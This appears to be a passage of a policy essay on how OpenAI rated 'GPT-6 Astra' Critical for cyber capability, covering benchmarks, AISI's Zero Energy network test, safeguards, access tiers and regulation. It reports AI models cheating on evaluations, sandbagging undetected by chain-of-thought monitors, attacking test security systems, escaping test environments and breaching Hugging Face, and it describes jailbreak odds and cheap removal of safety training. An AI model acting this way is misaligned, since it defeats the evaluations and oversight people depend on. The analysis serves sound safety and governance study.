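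| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacteria-infecting viruses evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI had difficulty setting thresholds for the three newer tasks, and surveyed 14 outside experts before choosing preliminary ones. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.60 could help design a new pathogen.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI published no equivalent figures for Critical. Models were solving nearly all of the tests it had used for High, so it replaced them with six newer benchmarks. It reports how GPT-6 Astra did on these, but with no stated cutoff for Critical, the decision depended on expert judgement. That may be unavoidable, since no benchmark closely resembles an attack on many well-defended systems, but it means outsiders can't tell what result would have kept the model at High.

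### Why a failed test proves little

A model can score below what it could achieve on a test if it has too few tools or too small a budget, or if it refuses to answer. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the weaker models. A developer that tested a weaker model without the harness would have underestimated what the model could do.

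Models also do better with more computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that raising an agent's computation limit changes both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Extra attempts have a similar effect. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, on a benchmark where models must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four.

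Refusals can also hide a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on the laboratory test, or 63.5% after OpenAI adjusted for questions the model refused. Anyone who got around the refusals would have access to that hidden ability, so for some tests OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" model, which it has trained to answer dangerous questions.

A high score can also be misleading, because a model may have memorized the answers or may cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, models had to choose the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some early versions of GPT-6 Astra worked out that there was only one, because a variable name in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

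Testing for dangerous abilities can itself do damage. In 2026, AI agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-6 Astra was not involved. OpenAI now runs the benchmark entirely offline, which makes cheating and escape harder. But real attackers have internet access, so running the test offline makes it less like a real attack and may lower the model's score.

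### The burden of proof

A developer can wait to act until tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, or act as soon as it cannot rule the capability out. The choice matters because testing may take weeks, during which someone could steal the model or the model could cause harm by itself.

How much doubt should trigger strict precautions depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that the precautions cost $50 million and would prevent all of the $5 billion in expected damage that a Critical model would otherwise cause. They are then worth taking whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 1% ($50 million ÷ $5 billion). A developer that waited until it was 90% sure could be accepting almost $4.5 billion in expected damage to save $50 million.

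No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a strict reading of "cannot be ruled out" would put every fairly capable model in the top tier. Developers need to decide how much doubt to accept, and OpenAI has not published a figure.

OpenAI used both standards for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before from several days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. The company tightened security around the model and kept testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the company now believed the model met the threshold.

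If OpenAI had waited for the second finding, its own framework would have given it no reason to apply Critical safeguards until 25 days later. The weaker standard is right for steps that a company can reverse, such as restricting access while it investigates. The public learns more from a positive finding. OpenAI had applied its High safeguards for biological weapons without direct evidence that a model could enable a novice to make them, but here it was prepared to say that the model had the ability.

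### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a broad goal. Most of what OpenAI published in September concerns the first condition.

The most striking score, GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, is among the weakest evidence that a model has crossed the line, because the benchmark measures how well a model can exploit flaws that someone else has found. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the code that fixed it, then has five attempts to build a working attack. One complete success earns full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 78.5%, according to noze.

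OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the model had learned about the flaws in training. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

On the new set, noze gives scores of 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fall from 100% to 39% does not show how much the model had memorized, because the two scores may not be comparable. The 100% score gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the 39% score as how often the model managed to run its own code. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is safer, and GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high on flaws that neither model should have seen.

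While working on this set, GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. OpenAI was testing whether the model could exploit known flaws, so this was unplanned evidence that it could find new ones. Another internal benchmark provides similar evidence. Its 22 challenges are based on the kind of software OpenAI uses in its own systems, and all but one involve zero-days. GPT-6 Astra solved ten of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

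The best evidence for the first condition comes from tests that OpenAI's own security experts supervised. They gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a widely used operating system, standard research tools and a goal. The model could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

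After 29 hours, the model had a working attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. The model took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the operating system and use one to give an ordinary user's account full control.

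Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included taking over a widely used database system and altering text messages on an up-to-date phone. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The model broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's sandbox was switched off.

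Irregular and OpenAI may disagree because their test conditions differed. OpenAI's experts allowed web access and dozens of helper agents, whereas Irregular worked without the public internet. If OpenAI's successes are genuine, they count for more than Irregular's failures, because a failed attempt doesn't disprove a successful one. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened", which neither defines.

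| Evidence | Condition | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on ExploitBench | First | Shows skill at exploiting known flaws, perhaps inflated by memory |
| 20 recent flaws | First | Shows the same skill on new material, plus two zero-days in one program |
| Attacks on a browser and an operating system | First | Shows zero-days found and exploited in two hardened products, with almost no human help |
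| Irregular's 226 challenges | First | Covers many real targets, but includes no success against a fully hardened one |
| Irregular's ten simulated operations | Second | Shows the model completing nine long attacks at least once, without establishing that the targets were hardened |

The evidence is weakest on the word "many", since OpenAI has described successful attacks on only two hardened products. Both can fairly be called critical, because they are very widely used and hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on browsers and operating systems. But OpenAI published no test on the specialized equipment that runs a power grid. The condition "without human intervention" is nearly met, since the experts' only recorded contribution to the research was to direct the model to the right version of the browser.

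OpenAI was still right to call the model Critical. A system that can break into a browser in 41 hours and an operating system in 12 can probably break into other products too, and underrating it would be a worse mistake than overrating it. But OpenAI inferred the breadth of its ability from only a few successes.

### From Mythos Preview to the UK's hardest network

Test results depend heavily on whether the testers have planted a way in, as tests of a different model five months earlier show. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI acknowledged that its simulations at the time had no active defenders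 and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

AISI explains that experts built these simulated networks with flaws already in them, arranged into a chain of steps. Mythos Preview's success therefore shows that it could exploit a long chain of planted flaws, but not that it could find unknown flaws in hardened software, which OpenAI's first condition requires. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on the browser and operating system are stronger evidence for that condition, because nobody had planted the flaws it used.

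AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike the earlier network, it had strong security controls and no planted way in. The models started on a connected computer, without any passwords for the network, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The figures below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

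| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, an attacker could make 100 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra for $16,800, much less than the yearly salary of one skilled hacker.

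This is the strongest published evidence for the second condition. The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

AISI also listed many limitations, which Zorz (2026) details in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The most important is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The test therefore does not show whether the models could have completed the whole attack from outside.

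The network also lacked a security team or AI system to respond to alarms, though its computers had automated protection. Many of the attacks took more than 15 hours, which might give such a team time to notice and shut the attacker out. Staying hidden may also require different skills. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

The network could have been slightly more hardened. AISI had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates released from September onwards. Meta describes a hardened network as one with every update in place, so this network would not meet that description.

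Other differences from real companies could have made the attack harder. The network had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that often give intruders a way in. Zorz adds that AISI thought better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is very likely at least 78%. That figure cannot be applied to other networks, because AISI ran all 12 attempts on the same one. The count for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out unfinished runs, which would overstate its success rate if any of them stopped because the model was stuck.

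AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. This is the right choice for classification, because OpenAI rates a model's capability before safeguards are applied. By December, the case for the second condition had become stronger than the case for the first. The second condition does not require success against "many" systems, although one simulated network is a small sample of hardened targets.

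### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that a model performs as well as it can. A model that detects a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less capable than it is.

Disguising a test is hard. In April 2026, AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and trying to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

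OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without its monitors detecting it when researchers told it to. These monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The model has more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. The experiment does not show whether the model sandbags on its own initiative.

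Testers can look for strange patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges and only 30% of the medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges, solving 17% of them and 15% of the medium ones, so a likelier explanation is that Irregular misjudged which challenges models would find difficult.

A model that suspects it is being tested may hide its abilities or behave better than it otherwise would, and either can make it look safer than it is. Hidden abilities don't cast doubt on GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser. To test behaviour, OpenAI set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when they were supposed to be solving a difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra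 never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence of safe behaviour if the model had recognized the trap.

The greatest danger is in fields where low scores keep a model out of the top tier. GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on all four tests for Critical biology. OpenAI also ran three of them on a helpful-only version, which did about equally badly, so refusals probably don't explain the results. Deliberate underperformance could, but there is no sign of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored similarly on the three tests where OpenAI compared the two models. Because the lower biology rating rests partly on what the model failed to do, it is less certain than a Critical rating in cybersecurity, which rests on what the model did.

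## What the top tier triggers and who decides

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached the top tier of its cyber scale. OpenAI's framework allows this because a model with good safeguards can be released even though the safeguards don't lower its tier. If a scale instead places models by the risk that remains after safeguards, its top tier means "do not release" rather than "handle with great care".

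### Placing a model before or after safeguards

A model that can break into hospital networks by itself is Critical on OpenAI's scale, however well its developer blocks requests to do so and limits full access to vetted security firms. On the residual-risk scale that Caputo and colleagues sketch, those protections could move the model to a lower tier. The top tier of that scale therefore contains only models that nobody has managed to make safe, so a ban on releasing them follows naturally.

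OpenAI's method is better for planning security, because a thief who steals the weights gets the model without its outer filters. Two models might both look acceptable after safeguards, one because it has little hacking ability and the other because a filter blocks nearly all misuse. If the filter fails, only the second becomes dangerous. Residual risk is closer to what the public needs to know about a release, but it is harder to check because it depends on how well each safeguard resists people trying to get around it.

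OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards and residual risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. OpenAI's framework requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical threshold for this.

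### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards such a model needs.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
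| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But the two-week pause followed the break-in, which OpenAI did not discover for a week (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks. These failures make it hard to tell how much delay the Critical rating would have caused on its own.

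Under the new security measures, OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved weights, isolated risky work from the internet and monitored every use of the model with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

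OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour is short enough to interrupt an attack that takes half a day, as Astra's attack on an operating system did, but too long to stop a model from copying a file of passwords.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its own rule. A strict reading of "halt further development" rules out all further training, but smaller-scale work continued after the two-week pause. OpenAI could reply that the requirements it published in August were the missing safeguards. But in 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was still promising a revision on 18 August, 11 days after it could no longer rule that level out. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*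 had pointed out the gap in 2025. If a company writes the rules for its top tier after a model arrives, it loses the main benefit of having tiers.

### Who got which version

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI gave Astra first to organizations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers within days. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to open it to more defenders through a setting called Daybreak Blue. Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) also describes a Daybreak Red setting for authorized attacks.

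OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that attackers could use a flaw) with standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorized practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has limits. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% under that setting.

The public release depends on those limits holding. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests that OpenAI had designed to trick earlier models, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at that refusal rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past Astra at least once.

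OpenAI adds classifiers that block dangerous answers, and it restricts or bans suspicious accounts. In its own searches, it found new tricks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them. Four outside firms found no tricks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, which is encouraging, but attackers have more time than the testers did.

### Whether release defeats the purpose of the top tier

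OpenAI's 2023 rules came closer to keeping models in the most restricted tier in the laboratory, as many people would expect. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* summed up Critical on the old scale as "do not train further".

The 2025 revision also changed the definition of Critical. A model originally had to find and exploit zero-days "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. It now qualifies if it can find and exploit them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". More models can therefore be rated Critical, but the rating restricts them less than before.

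The old rule might still have allowed the public version of Astra, because that version completes so few exploit requests that it could have scored medium after safeguards. The rule would have been less likely to allow the Daybreak Blue version, unless OpenAI counted customer vetting as a safeguard.

Some researchers want red lines, which *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. In 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed a red line for any system that can, by itself, carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss. Astra may well be over that line, in which case limiting its strongest functions to vetted customers would not be enough.

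The argument for release is that defenders need the same skills as attackers. A hospital cannot get a flaw fixed until someone finds it, and a working exploit helps engineers decide which reported flaws to fix first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work. Keeping the model in the laboratory would block all of that work, while rival developers kept improving models that attackers might use.

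How much defenders gain depends on how quickly they fix the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a review of the software flaws listed in Anthropic's public ledger. The reviewers counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total.

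The defensive argument justifies giving the strongest version to vetted defenders, especially those who can repair the software themselves. It is a weaker reason to release the public version, which refuses nearly all exploit work. The case for releasing that version depends mostly on its usefulness for other tasks, such as programming and science, and on its safeguards working.

### Access tiers and a ceiling

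Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. Qiaeru writes that 150 organizations in more than 15 countries had access by June. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public waited about two months for a model of that class with safeguards, whereas OpenAI planned to open Astra to subscribers within days of its first release.

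Limiting a model to a few users does not guarantee security. Qiaeru reports that a group on the chat service Discord reached the restricted model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose access rules that would apply to every developer:

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Weights |
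|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Public |
| 2 | Research and development | Users under controls that tighten as capability rises | Public or restricted |
| 3 | Frontier work with serious consequences | Vetted organizations, with records of their use | Not public |

A system goes into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. A developer could not put a powerful hacking model in tier 1 by calling it educational. Astra would almost certainly be in tier 3, so selling it to ordinary subscribers would break the rules even with the safeguards switched on.

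Above tier 3, Toh and Jain add a ceiling beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system, whoever the users are. OpenAI's cyber scale has no equivalent level. Toh and Jain base the ceiling on capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics, which makes it hard to place. Testers can roughly measure the first two, but the other three have no obvious test. A developer would need a more exact rule to know when to stop training.

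### Models that nobody can recall

Access tiers work only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot cut off a user, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw downloaded copies. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

A safeguard that anyone can easily remove should not count towards a lower tier. For open models, the distinction between capability before and after safeguards therefore largely disappears. To lower the tier, the developer has to make the model itself less capable of harm.

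The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so even with the removal, the new model scored 48 points higher.

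The small effect is not surprising, because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill applied to someone else's software. A developer can delete descriptions of attacks from the training data, but removing the model's ability to read code would ruin the product. A user could also train the model on the deleted material.

The score does not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. If a later test showed that it did, moving the model up a tier would not affect existing copies. A developer should therefore require stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before selling access through its own servers.

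### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, judged its own safeguards and earned the revenue from Astra's release. Outside firms tested the model, but the framework gives none of them a veto.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, makes this process more formal. For each serious risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead.

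The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has only three cyber tiers, and Astra fits the third, so OpenAI seems to need a fourth. Under the same document, OpenAI must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. A regulator can examine this record, but OpenAI still chooses the tiers.

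State laws also leave the line to the developer. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties of large developers:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
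| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois's audits go furthest beyond self-assessment, because an outsider will examine the developer's work every year. But a finding that a company followed its framework doesn't show that the framework sets the threshold at the right level.

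The federal government has intervened more forcefully, with less explanation. The executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

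The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Developers therefore cannot tell which test result would lead to an order to withdraw a model, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally. Equal treatment matters especially for Anthropic, which was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the day Astra was released.

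Publishing the details of some cyber tests could help attackers, so there is good reason to keep them secret. The government could still publish the capability level at which it will act, as companies already do.

### What experts want

Schuett and colleagues asked experts about these questions in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from a network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They could skip any question. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

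| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | +1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | +1.54 |
| Government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | +1.46 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether systems exceed them | +1.28 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set them | +1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
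| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

Of all 98 statements, the experts disagreed most with leaving thresholds to companies alone, an approach close to how OpenAI set its Critical level. They were much less sure what should happen after a model crosses a limit. They agreed that crossing a red line should lead to a pause (+1.27), but were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block release (0.00). They also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (+1.13).

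Respondents from the private sector tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while other respondents tended to support them (+0.52).

The survey is better evidence of what AI policy specialists think than of what would work. It took place almost two years before OpenAI had a Critical model. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds were.

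### Public and company line-drawing

The main reason for public control is that people outside the company bear most of the damage from a serious attack. A company earns money by releasing a model and may lose customers by holding it back, so it has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in favour of release. A public standard would also apply to every developer, which would make it easier for a careful company to wait.

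Companies can reply that they know their models best and can act faster. OpenAI announced new restrictions the day after it concluded that Astra might be Critical, whereas an agency can take years to write a rule. Governments also have their own interests, and officials may want a powerful hacking model for their spies or may use a safety rule against a company that has opposed them.

Both sides have a point because setting a threshold involves two decisions. The first is how much risk of a billion-dollar attack society should accept. This is a political question, as Caputo and colleagues stress, and a company's engineers have no special right to answer it. The second is which test results indicate that a model could carry out such an attack, a technical question whose answer changes with each generation of models.

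Legislators could set the acceptable risk after hearing from the people who would bear it. Companies could then propose capability thresholds to match, and accredited evaluators could check both the thresholds and the results. The evaluators would need funding that did not depend on pleasing the companies they examined. Toh and Jain similarly want independent bodies to publish the criteria for each tier and the evidence it requires.

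### Revising or lifting a tier

On a capability scale, a model stays in the top tier even if its safeguards improve. Moving it down would be reasonable if hardened systems became so well defended that the model could no longer break into them.

A company can also move a model to a lower tier by rewriting the tier's definition, and outsiders need to be able to tell when this has happened. California's SB 53 helps by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It would be safer still for the company to retest the model under the old definition and publish the results under both.

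Restrictions can loosen without a change of tier. OpenAI plans to extend Daybreak access in phases, and each new group of users adds some risk that someone who would misuse the model gains access to an account. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when a "significant change" in how it deploys a model makes the old reports out of date. A series of small expansions might never count as significant, even if together they extended access to the strongest version from a few dozen organizations to many thousands.

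OpenAI could prevent this by limiting how many users each safety assessment covers. Before going over the limit, it would have to show that it had caught attempts at misuse among existing users and that defenders were fixing the flaws they found.
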